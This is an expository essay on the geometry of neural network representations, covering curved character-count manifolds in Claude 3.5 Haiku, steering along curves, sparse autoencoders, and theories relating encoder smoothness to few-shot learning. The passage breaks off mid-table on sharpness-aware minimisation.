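Both needs arise when a language model continues text with a fixed line width, as in old emails or source code. It has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit, but its tokens aren't labelled with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

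The model's average activations at an early layer, taken for each character count from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. A single linear readout could still predict the count well (R² of 0.985). This is possible when a curve moves steadily in one direction as it twists, as a spiral staircase rises while it turns.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between putting all the counts on one line and giving each count its own dimension. On a line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, so the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Layers that rescale every vector to a standard length would then squeeze the line into an arc of at most 180 degrees. Giving each count its own dimension would keep the counts apart but take 150 dimensions.

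A simplified example shows what a few extra dimensions add. Place 150 counts on a circle, 2.4 degrees apart. The readout for 42 gives 1 for 42 and 0.9991 for 43, which is a very small difference. Now add two more pairs of dimensions, in which the points go round two and three times as fast, and rescale everything to length 1. The score becomes

(cos δ + cos 2δ + cos 3δ)/3,

where δ is the angle between two counts on the original circle. The score for 43 is now 0.9959, so the difference is nearly five times as large. The curve is 2.2 times as long as the circle and turns through 2.6 full circles instead of one. The extra bending is what lets a longer curve fit among vectors of the same length.

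As a side effect, the score no longer falls steadily with distance, but drops below zero, recovers to about zero at 120 degrees and drops again. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Claude's counts. Waves like these, used to approximate the real curve, captured at most 10 percent less of the variation than the best possible set of dimensions. The ripples and the curvature also grew over the first few layers, as the model's estimate of the count became sharper.

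The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. An attention head uses a dot product to measure how well two tokens match. Some heads first rotate the count's curve so that it lines up with the width's curve at a small offset. If the curves were circles, the dot product would be cos(θ_width − θ_count − offset), which peaks when a particular number of characters remain. If they were straight lines, the dot product would only multiply the two numbers together, which gives no peak. One head isn't precise enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

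The last step needs less curvature. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word matter only over a short range. Late in the network, they lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces with moderate bends, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

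Gurnee and colleagues tested the explanation by intervening. When they deleted the curve's main dimensions at one early layer, predictions got much worse before line breaks but hardly changed elsewhere. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, within the six dimensions alone, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the line break, whereas most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

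People can therefore understand a strongly curved representation well enough to manipulate it, but doing so took a lot of work. The team first looked for straight, one-dimensional representations and made little progress until they used an automated method to find some leads. Knowing the true count for every token also helped. They warn that the geometric approach takes researchers a lot of time and is hard to apply to concepts without a natural scale.

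### Steering along a curve

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The usual method adds a fixed vector, such as the average activation for Friday minus the average for Tuesday, which moves the representation in a straight line. If the representations lie on a curve, a straight line leaves it, which is the same problem Braunsmann and colleagues had with their rotating cow. On an ideal circle of weekdays, the point halfway between Tuesday and Friday is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, and the seven days' scores differ less than a quarter as much there as on the circle.

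Braunsmann and colleagues flattened the representations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead used a curved path through them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the model's activations either along this curve or along a straight line.

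Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent along the straight line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones (lower is better) and how well distances between activations, measured in a straight line or along the curve, matched distances between outputs.

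| Concept | Straying, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Correlation, along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

This comparison favours the curve because the curve passes close to the average activation for every day in between, while the straight line uses only the two ends. A reverse test avoids that advantage. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. In the test on months, the fitted curve explained 75 percent of the variation in the path they found, and a straight line explained 32 percent. In the test on ages, the curve explained only 47 percent and the line 24 percent.

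Synthetic data make it possible to vary curvature on its own. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied it from 0.1 to 20 on artificial surfaces. It reports that straight-line steering broke down once curvature passed about 8, while a non-linear method remained stable. The difference grew with stronger steering.

Steering in a straight line can also change properties it was meant to preserve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. Its activations formed a curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line to a mean of 500 made the predicted spread much too wide, while steering along the curve kept it close to the correct value. An independent replication confirmed this result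 but, even with the original code, didn't reproduce one set of figures on how well readouts for intermediate means can be interpolated from their neighbours.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that linear classifiers separated the nine means with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the layer. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 was much less useful further along the curve. Concepts on a curve can therefore be easy to detect with linear methods but hard to change with them.

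These results show that changing a representation requires following its shape, but they don't prove that the models need the curves. The days of the week are the clearest case for necessary curvature. They form a closed loop, which must turn through at least 360 degrees in total, so no penalty could straighten it without separating Sunday from Monday. Ages and letters have a beginning and an end, so a suitable penalty might straighten their representations with some loss of precision.

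### Do interpretability tools break curves into pieces?

The automated method that gave Gurnee and colleagues their leads belongs to the same family as the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which is probably the most popular tool for finding concepts in activations. An SAE rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. It computes z = ReLU(xW), a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and reconstructs x as zD, where each row of D is one direction. Training minimises

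‖x − zD‖² + λ R(z),

where R penalises using many directions at once. Each direction, with its number in z, is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Sparse autoencoders work best if each concept has its own direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a concept lies on a curve. In the best case, a small fixed group of features spans the space containing the curve and acts as a coordinate system. At the other extreme, which they call shattering, each feature covers a short stretch of the curve. In between, which they call dilution, many features overlap and none has a clear role.

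On artificial data with known shapes, the SAEs captured the curves compactly only when the number of active features was about right. Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, some features indicated the decade, while others were active for years with the same final digit.

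The labels of such features can be misleading. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE represented it with 23 features, whose labels included words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history and the boundaries between HTML tags. It would be hard to guess from the individual labels that the features represented rhyme.

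This gives some support to the claim that flatter representations are easier to interpret, since a concept on a straight line through the origin would need only one feature. But the problem is partly due to the tool. Bhalla and colleagues recovered several curves, including ones for temperature and colour, by grouping features according to which ones tend to activate together or exclude each other. Comparing the features' directions didn't work. They consider the grouping method a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things. The pieces also aren't necessarily arbitrary, since Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts in much the same way.

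A newer method avoids the problem by replacing single directions with small groups of directions. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes how the method limits the number of active groups but lets activations take any shape within each group. In DINOv3, a vision model, one group covered arches, and the position within the group changed smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top. The accompanying paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), reports that such groups describe activations more compactly than single directions do. Across 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, groups of 16 dimensions typically had an effective dimension of two to four.

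In an older vision model, Fel and colleagues found a group that represented the orientation of a curved line. Some of its dimensions completed one cycle for each full turn of the line, and others completed two or more, as in the simplified counting example. However, a representation can use several dimensions without being curved. For example, points that fill a flat disc need two dimensions, but the disc has no curvature.

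### Curvature in image classifiers

Kaufman and Azencot measured curvature in trained image classifiers. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the average principal curvature was 0.00016 for the raw images. It rose steeply in the first block of layers, stayed at roughly 0.1 through most of the network, and jumped to 3.0 in the final layer. Twelve trained networks of two designs showed the same pattern. In untrained networks of one of these designs, curvature fell almost to zero in the later layers, so training produces the final rise.

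The final jump in curvature, divided by the average curvature of all layers, correlated closely with accuracy. This held across networks, subsets of 10 to 100 classes, and stages of training. Kaufman and Azencot suggest that the final layer gathers images of the same class into sharply curved peaks, which makes the classes easier to separate.

That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence that a good representation has to be curved. The jump occurs between the last hidden representation and the class scores, and a few-shot learner would normally reuse the representation and discard the scores. The layer between them is linear, so it can't bend a straight line, but it can sharpen an existing bend. For example, shrinking the parabola y = x²/2 tenfold in the x direction turns it into y = 50x² and raises its curvature at the bottom from 1 to 100. Shrinking all the class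 scores would also enlarge the jump, as in the earlier rescaling example.

Their experiment with mixup suggests that much of the curvature in the middle of a network is unnecessary. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion. Compared with ordinary regularised training, it reduced curvature about tenfold in most layers of a 50-layer network, while the normalised jump barely changed (13 instead of 14). Without any regularisation, the jump was only 8. A related method that blends hidden representations instead of images hardly affected curvature, so blending doesn't always flatten a network.

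### Could a penalty keep the useful bends?

Supporters of smoothing may reply that a curve can bend a lot overall while changing direction gradually. The simplified counting curve turns through 2.6 full circles in total, but only by about 6 degrees from one count to the next. If random noise scattered the points by much more than their spacing, the curve would turn by about 120 degrees at each step. A penalty might remove that jaggedness without changing the broad bends.

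A short calculation supports this, at least for weak penalties. Suppose that without a penalty, a wave that goes round k times has size b, and that moving it to size a costs (a − b)². A penalty on the squared second derivative adds λk⁴a², because each derivative multiplies the wave by k. The total is lowest at

a = b / (1 + λk⁴).

With λ = 0.0001, a wave with k = 3 keeps 99 percent of its size, while jitter with k = 30 keeps about 1 percent. With λ = 0.1, the wave with k = 3 keeps only 11 percent. Most of what remains is a plain circle, on which neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart.

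Real penalties act less selectively, because they measure change with respect to the input rather than the count. As the half-circle example showed, an encoder can have zero second derivatives and still preserve a curve that is already in the data. But Claude has to build its counting curve. In the first layer, each counting head produces a nearly straight line, and the bends appear only when the model adds the heads' outputs together. A penalty on the encoder's second derivatives could interfere with building the curve, even if the finished curve is smooth.

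Researchers could tell jaggedness from useful bends by measuring the turning angle at several spacings along a known concept. On a smooth curve, doubling a small spacing roughly doubles the angle, whereas independent noise keeps it near 120 degrees. The path curvature of a sentence can't distinguish the two, because successive words needn't have neighbouring values of any concept. Kaufman and Azencot's estimate can't either, because it uses copies of an image that differ only in its faintest details, so it only measures bending at a very small scale.

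Comparing distances along the curve with differences in the model's output, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, would show more about how the curve relates to the model's behavior. Noise makes a curve longer without changing the output, so the two should match less well when the curve is jagged. But only an intervention can show that a bend is useful. One could train the same model with increasingly strong penalties and track both the turning angles and the accuracy of its line breaks. If fine-scale turning falls while the line breaks stay accurate, the penalty is removing jaggedness. Once the line breaks start to miss by a few characters, the penalty has begun to remove bends that the model needs.

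## Why might smoothness reduce the number of examples needed?

A class is easy to learn when an encoder gives its members similar representations. If spaniels lie close together in latent space and far from terriers, a few labelled spaniels are enough to show where the rest will be. A smooth encoder's output changes little between similar inputs, so such an encoder seems likely to produce these tight groups. Munn and colleagues turned this idea into a chain of inequalities, which is the strongest theoretical argument available that smoothness reduces the number of labels needed.

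The argument concerns the nearest-mean classifier, a very simple few-shot learner that averages the representations of the labelled examples in each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closest average. It can misclassify an input because the input is unusual for its class, or because an average of so few examples is inaccurate. Both problems cause more errors when the representations within each class are more spread out, and fewer when the classes are farther apart.

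### From gentle slopes to tight classes

The first step is the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary over a distribution Q of inputs:

Var_f(Q) ≤ c · E ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖²_F = c · GC(f, Q).

The left side is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the representations from their mean. The right side is geometric complexity multiplied by a constant c that depends on the inputs but not on f. For inputs from a standard normal distribution, c is 1. The function 10x has a geometric complexity of 100 everywhere, so its variance can be at most 100, and it is exactly 100. Stretching the inputs increases c.

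The inequality holds when the data are well connected, because a function that varies across them must have a nonzero slope at some data points. It fails when the data form separate clusters. For example, a function can be 0 on one of two equally sized clusters and 1 on the other, with zero slope at every data point. Its variance is then 1/4 but its geometric complexity is zero, so no value of c is large enough. With a few data points between the clusters, c would be finite but possibly very large.

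Munn and colleagues consider such cases pathological, and note that normal distributions, many mixtures of them and most other standard distributions satisfy the inequality. But real classes may split into separate groups. A "telephone" class, for example, contains rotary phones and smartphones, with few pictures in between.

### From tight classes to few errors

The second step comes from Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. They compare the spread of two classes with the distance d between their means:

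V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2d²).

If both classes have variance 1 and their means are 4 apart, V is 2/32 = 0.0625. Halving every value in the representation cuts the variances to 0.25 and the distance to 2, which leaves V at 0.5/8 = 0.0625. Smoothing therefore helps only if it reduces the spread within classes proportionally more than the distance between them.

In trained classifiers, V tends to fall towards zero, while the class means spread out until they are about equally far apart. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this pattern, called neural collapse, in 2020.

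Galanti and colleagues show that a small V guarantees few errors. By the triangle inequality, the classifier can mistake a member of class 1 for class 2 only if the input lies at least d/4 from its own class mean, or if the errors in the two estimated means add up to at least d/2. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, so the first event has a probability of at most 16 Var₁/d². The mean of n examples has an n-th of the variance of a single one, which limits the probability of the second event to 8(Var₁ + Var₂)/(nd²). Adding these up over the k − 1 possible wrong answers and averaging over classes gives

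error ≤ 16 (k − 1) (1 + 1/n) · average V.

This bound is loose. For the two classes above with five labelled examples each, it is 16 × 1.2 × 0.0625 = 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound improves if each class is spherically symmetric, meaning that it spreads equally in all p dimensions of the latent space. Only the spread towards the other class then causes errors, so the 1 in the bracket becomes 1/p. With 512 dimensions, the bound falls to 0.20.

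Even that is far too pessimistic for normally distributed classes. If a variance of 1 is divided equally among 512 directions, the standard deviation in each direction is 0.044, and the midpoint between the means is 45 standard deviations from each mean.

### The bound for known classes

Replacing each class's variance with c times its geometric complexity connects the two steps. No single class can have more than k times the average geometric complexity, so

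average V ≤ c · GC(f) / (k − 1) · Σ 1/d_ij²,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different classes. Putting this into the error bound gives

error ≤ 16 c (1/p + 1/n) · GC(f) · Σ 1/d_ij²,

plus a small term for estimating geometric complexity from a sample. Like V, the main term stays the same when the whole representation shrinks.

The constant c is the main weakness. Munn and colleagues had no independent measurement of it, so they estimated a lower bound of about 1,000 by comparing the two sides of the first inequality in their own training runs. The error bound they plotted with this value was fairly close to the measured error. But a lower bound on c can't guarantee an upper bound on error, and the match is close partly because they fitted c to their training runs.

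The plot is also for a network with 1,024 latent dimensions and 5,000 labelled examples per class. With five examples per class, the bracket (1/p + 1/n) would be about 170 times as large, and the bound would almost certainly exceed 1. The factor 1/p is another problem, because Galanti and colleagues derived it only for spherically symmetric classes, and Munn and colleagues don't state that condition. Without the factor 1/p, the bound for their network would be 850 times as large.

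The proposition assumes the Poincaré inequality for all the classes mixed together, but its proof applies the inequality to each class separately. The variance of two equally common classes mixed together includes d²/4 from the distance between their means, so any constant c valid for the mixture must satisfy c · GC ≥ d²/4. The upper limit on V for two classes, 2c · GC/d², therefore can't be less than 0.5, which is eight times the value in the example. For ten classes, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 4.5.

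This minimum disappears if the inequality is assumed only within each class, because the encoder can then be flat inside the classes and steep between them. This is probably the better reading of the argument, but it requires each class to be well connected on its own.

### The bound for new classes

Few-shot learning usually involves classes that the encoder has never seen. Galanti and colleagues treat the old and new classes as random draws from one large collection of classes, much as statisticians treat individual data points. If V is small on average for many old classes, it should also be small for new ones:

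expected V for new classes ≤ average V for old classes + R₁ + R₂.

R₁ measures how flexible the set of possible encoders is, and R₂ allows for an unlucky draw of classes. Both shrink roughly as 1/√k as the number of old classes k grows. The second is

R₂ = (1 + 4M/Δ) · 2 √(log(1/δ)) · v / (√k · Δ²),

where M is the length of the longest representation, v is the largest variance of any class and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Δ is the smallest distance between the means of any two classes, old or new, under any encoder that training might have produced. Munn and colleagues replace the variances with c times geometric complexity, so that a smoother encoder lowers the whole bound.

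The correction terms can easily be larger than the quantity of interest. With 100 old classes, a largest variance of 1, a longest representation of length 4 and a 5 percent chance of failure, R₂ is 0.11 if no two means are closer than 4. That is already more than the 0.0625 in the example. If just one pair of means is 1 apart, R₂ rises to 5.9. Neural collapse keeps the old means apart, but training does nothing to separate the new ones.

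Munn and colleagues therefore add a condition that each new class must be an even mixture of old ones, as "dog" is a mixture of breeds. The new class's geometric complexity then can't exceed that of the least smooth old class. Its mean is also the centre of a group of evenly spaced old means, which keeps it away from the other means. They admit the condition is hard to check in practice.

The new classes may not be tight even when the condition holds. Suppose an encoder has collapsed each of five dog breeds and five cat breeds to a point, with all ten points the same distance apart. The new classes "dog" and "cat" are then even mixtures of five separate points each, and V between them is 2. With one labelled example of each class, a nearest-mean classifier would be wrong 40 percent of the time, because a beagle is no closer to a labelled poodle than to a labelled Siamese. The classifier would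 make no mistakes if it had the exact class means.

Galanti and colleagues found that collapse carries over to new classes to some extent. When they raised the number of old classes from 5 to 60, V on new classes fell and few-shot accuracy rose. But on three of their four datasets, V remained much higher for new classes than for old ones.

### The direction and dimension of the spread

The dogs and cats example shows that total spread is a crude measure. Each class is spread out, but none of that spread lies along the line between the two class means, so using the exact means gives perfect results. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) presents a theory from neuroscience that accounts for the direction of the spread. It treats each class as an ellipsoid and predicts the error of a nearest-mean classifier instead of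 bounding it.

Their prediction for members of class a, when the alternative is class b and there are m labelled examples of each, is H(SNR). H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ½ [ S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m ] / √( 1/(D m) + O_b/m + O_a ).

- S is the signal, the squared distance between the means divided by R_a², the total variance of class a.
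- The second term in the numerator is a bias. With few examples, the classifier tends to assign too many inputs to the more compact class.
- D is the effective number of dimensions in which class a spreads. If λ_i is its variance in direction i, then D = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i².
- O_a and O_b measure how far the spread of each class overlaps with the line between the means.

O_a is the only term not divided by m, so more examples can't remove it. In the earlier example, with variances of 1 and means 4 apart, suppose all the spread lies along the line between the means. The midpoint is then two standard deviations from each mean, and 2.3 percent of each class falls on the wrong side of it even with unlimited examples.

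Raising the dimension D can lower the predicted error even when V stays the same. For example, if two classes have equal size and no overlap, with one example each and a squared distance between means of half the class variance, then V is 2 and the SNR is √D/4. With 16 dimensions the SNR is 1, which predicts an error of 16 percent. With 64 dimensions it is 2, and the predicted error falls to 2.3 percent. This happens because random deviations in the test input and the labelled example are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so they interfere less with each other.

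High dimension helps only when the total spread stays the same. Smoothing may flatten a class into fewer dimensions, and the second part of Katende's penalty favours representations that occupy few dimensions, but either can still lower the error if it reduces the total variation enough. For example, if smoothing removed all variation along 48 of the 64 directions, the variance would fall to a quarter and S would rise fourfold. The SNR would then double from 2 to 4, even though D had fallen to 16. Squeezing the same amount of variation into fewer directions would raise the error.

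Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on a 50-layer image classifier trained on 1,000 classes. They used a nearest-mean classifier to tell apart pairs of classes drawn from 1,000 new ones, such as coatis and numbats. Accuracy averaged 92.0 percent with one example per class and 98.6 percent with five. With five examples, it was 66 percent on raw pixels and 56 percent on the representations of an untrained network. Chance is 50 percent with two classes, and the usual five-way tests are harder.

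The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones across pairs of classes, including pairs where the classifier recognised one class much more often than the other. Given one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, it recognised 87 percent of the prairie gentians but only 44 percent of the plumbagos.

The formula also worked on recordings of 168 neurons in the macaque visual cortex, where five examples gave 84 percent accuracy on pairs drawn from 64 computer-generated objects. In the artificial networks, few-shot accuracy improved from layer to layer. The early layers improved it by greatly increasing the dimension of each class and reducing the overlap. The last few layers improved it by moving the classes further apart, while dimension fell again.

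Other researchers have found the theory useful too. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied it to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, and found that differences in accuracy between regions of human visual cortex came mainly from the distance between class means, while differences in accuracy between layers of artificial networks came mostly from dimension. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory to Llama 3 8B, and *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies it to networks that learn abstract rules.

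The newest work turns the point about direction into a guarantee. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, study encoders trained without labels. They replace total variance with the variance along the line between the means:

Ṽ = (variance of the class along that line) / d².

With many examples and classes of similar size, the probability of mistaking one class for another is at most about 4Ṽ, and no smaller multiple of Ṽ is a valid limit for every distribution. In the example, Ṽ is 0.0625 if all the spread lies along the line, which gives a limit of 25 percent. If the spread is even over 512 dimensions, the limit is 0.05 percent. Total spread makes the estimated means less accurate, so it still appears in correction terms, which shrink as the number of examples grows. The theorem applies only with at least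 ten examples per class, so it doesn't cover one-shot or five-shot learning.

Luthra and colleagues trained encoders with four different methods for 1,000 passes through a set of photographs. Ṽ started between 0.5 and 2 and fell to between about 0.03 and 0.125, while the ratio based on total variance fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. This weakens the case for geometric complexity as an explanation of few-shot learning, because the Poincaré inequality limits total variance, and these encoders became good at separating classes without reducing total variance much. A Jacobian penalty based on the Frobenius norm also penalises slopes in every latent direction equally, including directions that don't affect the decision.

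They also found that if Ṽ is small for two unrelated tasks, such as sorting pictures by colour and sorting them by shape, the directions that separate the classes must be nearly perpendicular. For two-class tasks with equal gaps between the classes, the cosine between the directions is at most 2√Ṽ, or 0.2 when Ṽ is 0.01. In an experiment with artificial images, the directions for colour, background, shape and size did become almost perpendicular during training. Representations that suit few-shot learning may therefore also keep concepts apart, which would help interpretability by making the concepts easier to find. This effect comes from low spread in particular directions, though, and does not require the encoder to be smooth overall.

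### When smoothness suits the task

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, ask which tasks a given representation makes easy. They study a population of neurons whose responses r(θ) encode a stimulus θ, such as the angle of a striped pattern. A linear readout learns a target function y(θ) from P examples. Its predictions depend on the responses only through the kernel, which measures how similar the responses to two stimuli are:

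K(θ, θ′) = (1/N) Σ_i r_i(θ) r_i(θ′) = Σ_k λ_k ψ_k(θ) ψ_k(θ′).

N is the number of neurons. The second form splits the kernel into basic patterns ψ_k, each with a strength λ_k. For responses to an angle, these patterns are typically waves of different frequencies. Any target the readout can learn is a weighted sum of the same patterns, y = Σ v_k ψ_k, and the average squared error after P examples is approximately

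E = κ²/(1 − γ) · Σ_k v_k² / (λ_k P + κ)².

The numbers κ and γ depend on P and the strengths λ_k, but not on the task. On average, the readout recovers a fraction λ_k P/(λ_k P + κ) of each pattern. Suppose that κ is 1 after ten examples. The readout has then learned 91 percent of a pattern with strength 1, but only 9 percent of a pattern with strength 0.01. It learns quickly when the strong patterns in the code account for most of the target. Bordelon and Pehlevan call this code–task alignment and measure it by the share of the target that the k strongest patterns account for:

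C(k) = Σ_{j≤k} v_j² / Σ_j v_j².

A code that varies smoothly with the stimulus has most of its strength at low frequencies, so it makes slowly varying targets easy to learn and rapidly varying ones hard. In a simulation, the smooth code learned the target cos θ − 0.6 cos 4θ almost perfectly from 12 examples, while a rapidly varying code failed. For the target cos 6θ − cos 8θ, the results were reversed. With 120 examples, both codes learned both targets.

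Bordelon and Pehlevan also compared three infinitely differentiable codes that differed in how wide a range of angles each neuron responded to. After about ten examples, a medium width matched to the target did best and the narrowest did worst. With many examples, the narrowest did best. They give other cases in which a code that isn't differentiable outperforms one that is. The best degree of smoothness depends on both the task and the number of examples.

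Recordings from the visual cortex of mice fit the theory. A readout of these neurons learned to sort striped images faster when the correct answer changed slowly with the angle of the stripes, and the formula predicted the learning curves accurately. The same region was poorly suited to distinguishing pictures of birds and mice, because the target was spread about equally over strong and weak patterns.

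A code can also be too insensitive for a task. In a model of the visual cortex, cells that ignored the exact position of stripes in an image made it easier to learn tasks about the stripes' angle. But a readout that used only those cells couldn't learn a task about position, no matter how many examples it was given. Similarly, if a code represents terriers and spaniels identically, a readout can't learn to tell them apart.

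Alignment also explains why Munn and colleagues need new classes to be mixtures of old ones. After complete neural collapse, a representation depends only on which old class the input belongs to, so every pattern in the kernel with nonzero strength is constant within each old class. A readout can therefore learn any regrouping of the old classes, but not a distinction within one of them.

Rotating a representation doesn't change its kernel, so a linear readout learns just as quickly when the colour and size axes are rotated as when they are easy to interpret.

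### Does any of this favour low curvature?

The theories attribute learning from few examples to different properties. Munn and colleagues emphasise a small average slope relative to the gaps between classes. Sorscher and colleagues emphasise distance between classes, high dimension for a given spread, and little overlap between that spread and the line between the class means. Bordelon and Pehlevan emphasise a match between the code and the task. None of their formulas contains the encoder's second derivatives, the quantity that Katende proposes to penalise.

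For a code on a circle, smoothness can indirectly affect the number of examples needed. A second-derivative penalty shifts strength towards low frequencies, as in the counting example. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan's account, this shift helps only if the target is also low-frequency.

A second-derivative penalty can hinder neural collapse. To gather two neighbouring classes into tight groups, an encoder has to be nearly flat inside each class and steep at the boundary, so its slope has to change, which the penalty discourages. Suppose one class fills the interval from −1 to 0 and the other the interval from 0 to 1. The table compares an encoder that copies its input with one that computes the S-shaped function tanh(3x). The last two rows are divided by the squared distance between the class means, so that rescaling the representation doesn't affect them.

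| Quantity | x | tanh(3x) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread relative to the gap (V) | 0.083 | 0.032 |
| Average squared slope | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Average squared second derivative | 0 | 6.1 |

The S-shaped encoder is better by Munn and colleagues' standard, and a slope penalty measured relative to the gap would slightly favour it. A second-derivative penalty would instead favour the encoder that copies its input, which does not bring members of a class closer together.

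## Do smoother representations learn new classes from fewer examples?

In a standard few-shot image experiment, researchers train an encoder on a set of base classes, then test it on many small tasks built from classes that were not in its training data. A five-way, five-shot task has five new classes with five labelled images each. To test whether smoothness helps, researchers would have to make one encoder smoother than another, keep everything else equal, and compare their accuracy on the new classes. That is difficult because almost anything that makes a network smoother also changes something else.

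### Smoothness as a by-product of training settings

Munn and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on ten classes from CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, with 540 training images per class. They drew 100 five-way tasks from the remaining classes and, for each task, fitted a linear readout to five labelled images per class. Over 100,000 training steps, they tracked the encoder's smoothness, measured by its geometric complexity on the ten old classes, along with accuracy on the new tasks and V, the ratio of the spread within the new classes to the distance between them. They averaged the results over five random starts.

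In this experiment, they varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.5, the batch size from 8 to 128 and the weight decay from 0 to 0.0005, one at a time, rather than penalising geometric complexity. In all three series, the settings that lowered geometric complexity also lowered V and raised accuracy on the new classes. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, which used three learning rates, a 16-layer network and ten classes from the photograph collection mini-ImageNet.

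This supports the theory. V doesn't depend on scale, so shrinking the representations can't explain its fall. The pattern also held for the other CIFAR classes, which can't be made by mixing the original ten, so the bound for new classes gives no guarantee there. This is encouraging for the general idea, but the bound doesn't explain the result.

The smoother encoders may have been better encoders overall. In Munn and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, networks with lower geometric complexity were also more accurate on the classes they had trained on. If the smoother CIFAR-FS networks were too, we would expect them to do better on new classes, whatever made them more accurate. For example, 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 may not have been enough to train the network well. It would help to compare encoders that differ in smoothness but are equally accurate on the old classes. Rosca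 and colleagues' digit classifiers showed that such pairs exist, at least for easy tasks.

Longer training can't explain all three series. With 5,400 training images, 100,000 steps go through the data about 2,370 times at a batch size of 128, but only 148 times at a batch size of 8. The small batches did better even though they made far fewer passes through the data. But small batches and high learning rates also tend to lead training to flat regions of the loss, and that flatness could cause both the smoothness and the few-shot accuracy.

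Munn and colleagues also penalised geometric complexity directly in one experiment, with a fixed learning rate and batch size. Stronger penalties gave tighter classes. However, this was a single run on CIFAR-10, and the penalty acted on the class scores because differentiating it on the full representation took too much computation. The random-vector estimate of the Jacobian norm would probably have reduced the computation enough to penalise the representation itself. The experiment didn't test new classes, so it is evidence that a slope penalty tightens classes, but not that it improves few-shot learning.

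### Flat minima as a rival explanation

Li, Trapp and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness Improves Backbone Generalisation in Few-shot Classification*, tested loss flatness without trying to smooth the network in its input. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights θ:

max L(θ + ε) over all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

In a narrow valley of the loss, a small change in the weights can raise the loss sharply. SAM therefore favours wide valleys, where the worst nearby loss is lower.

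Li and colleagues tested SAM on Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets ranging from bird photographs to handwritten characters. They trained a separate 18-layer network on each of eight datasets, then adapted a small number of extra weights to each few-shot task. SAM raised average accuracy from 76.0 to 77.7 percent on new classes from those eight datasets, and from 76.8 to 78.6 percent on five other datasets. Traffic signs account for more than 60 percent of the second gain, and the other four datasets gained only 0.8 points on average. With a different adaptation method that combines features from all eight networks, SAM raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the original datasets and lowered it by 0.4 points on the others.

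Favouring flat minima can therefore improve few-shot learning, at least modestly, but flatness may not be the reason. Li and colleagues also measured the sharpness of each network's loss as the sum of its second derivatives over all the weights. The table lists this sharpness alongside few-shot accuracy on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, SAM (%) | Sharpness, ordinary training | Sharpness, SAM |
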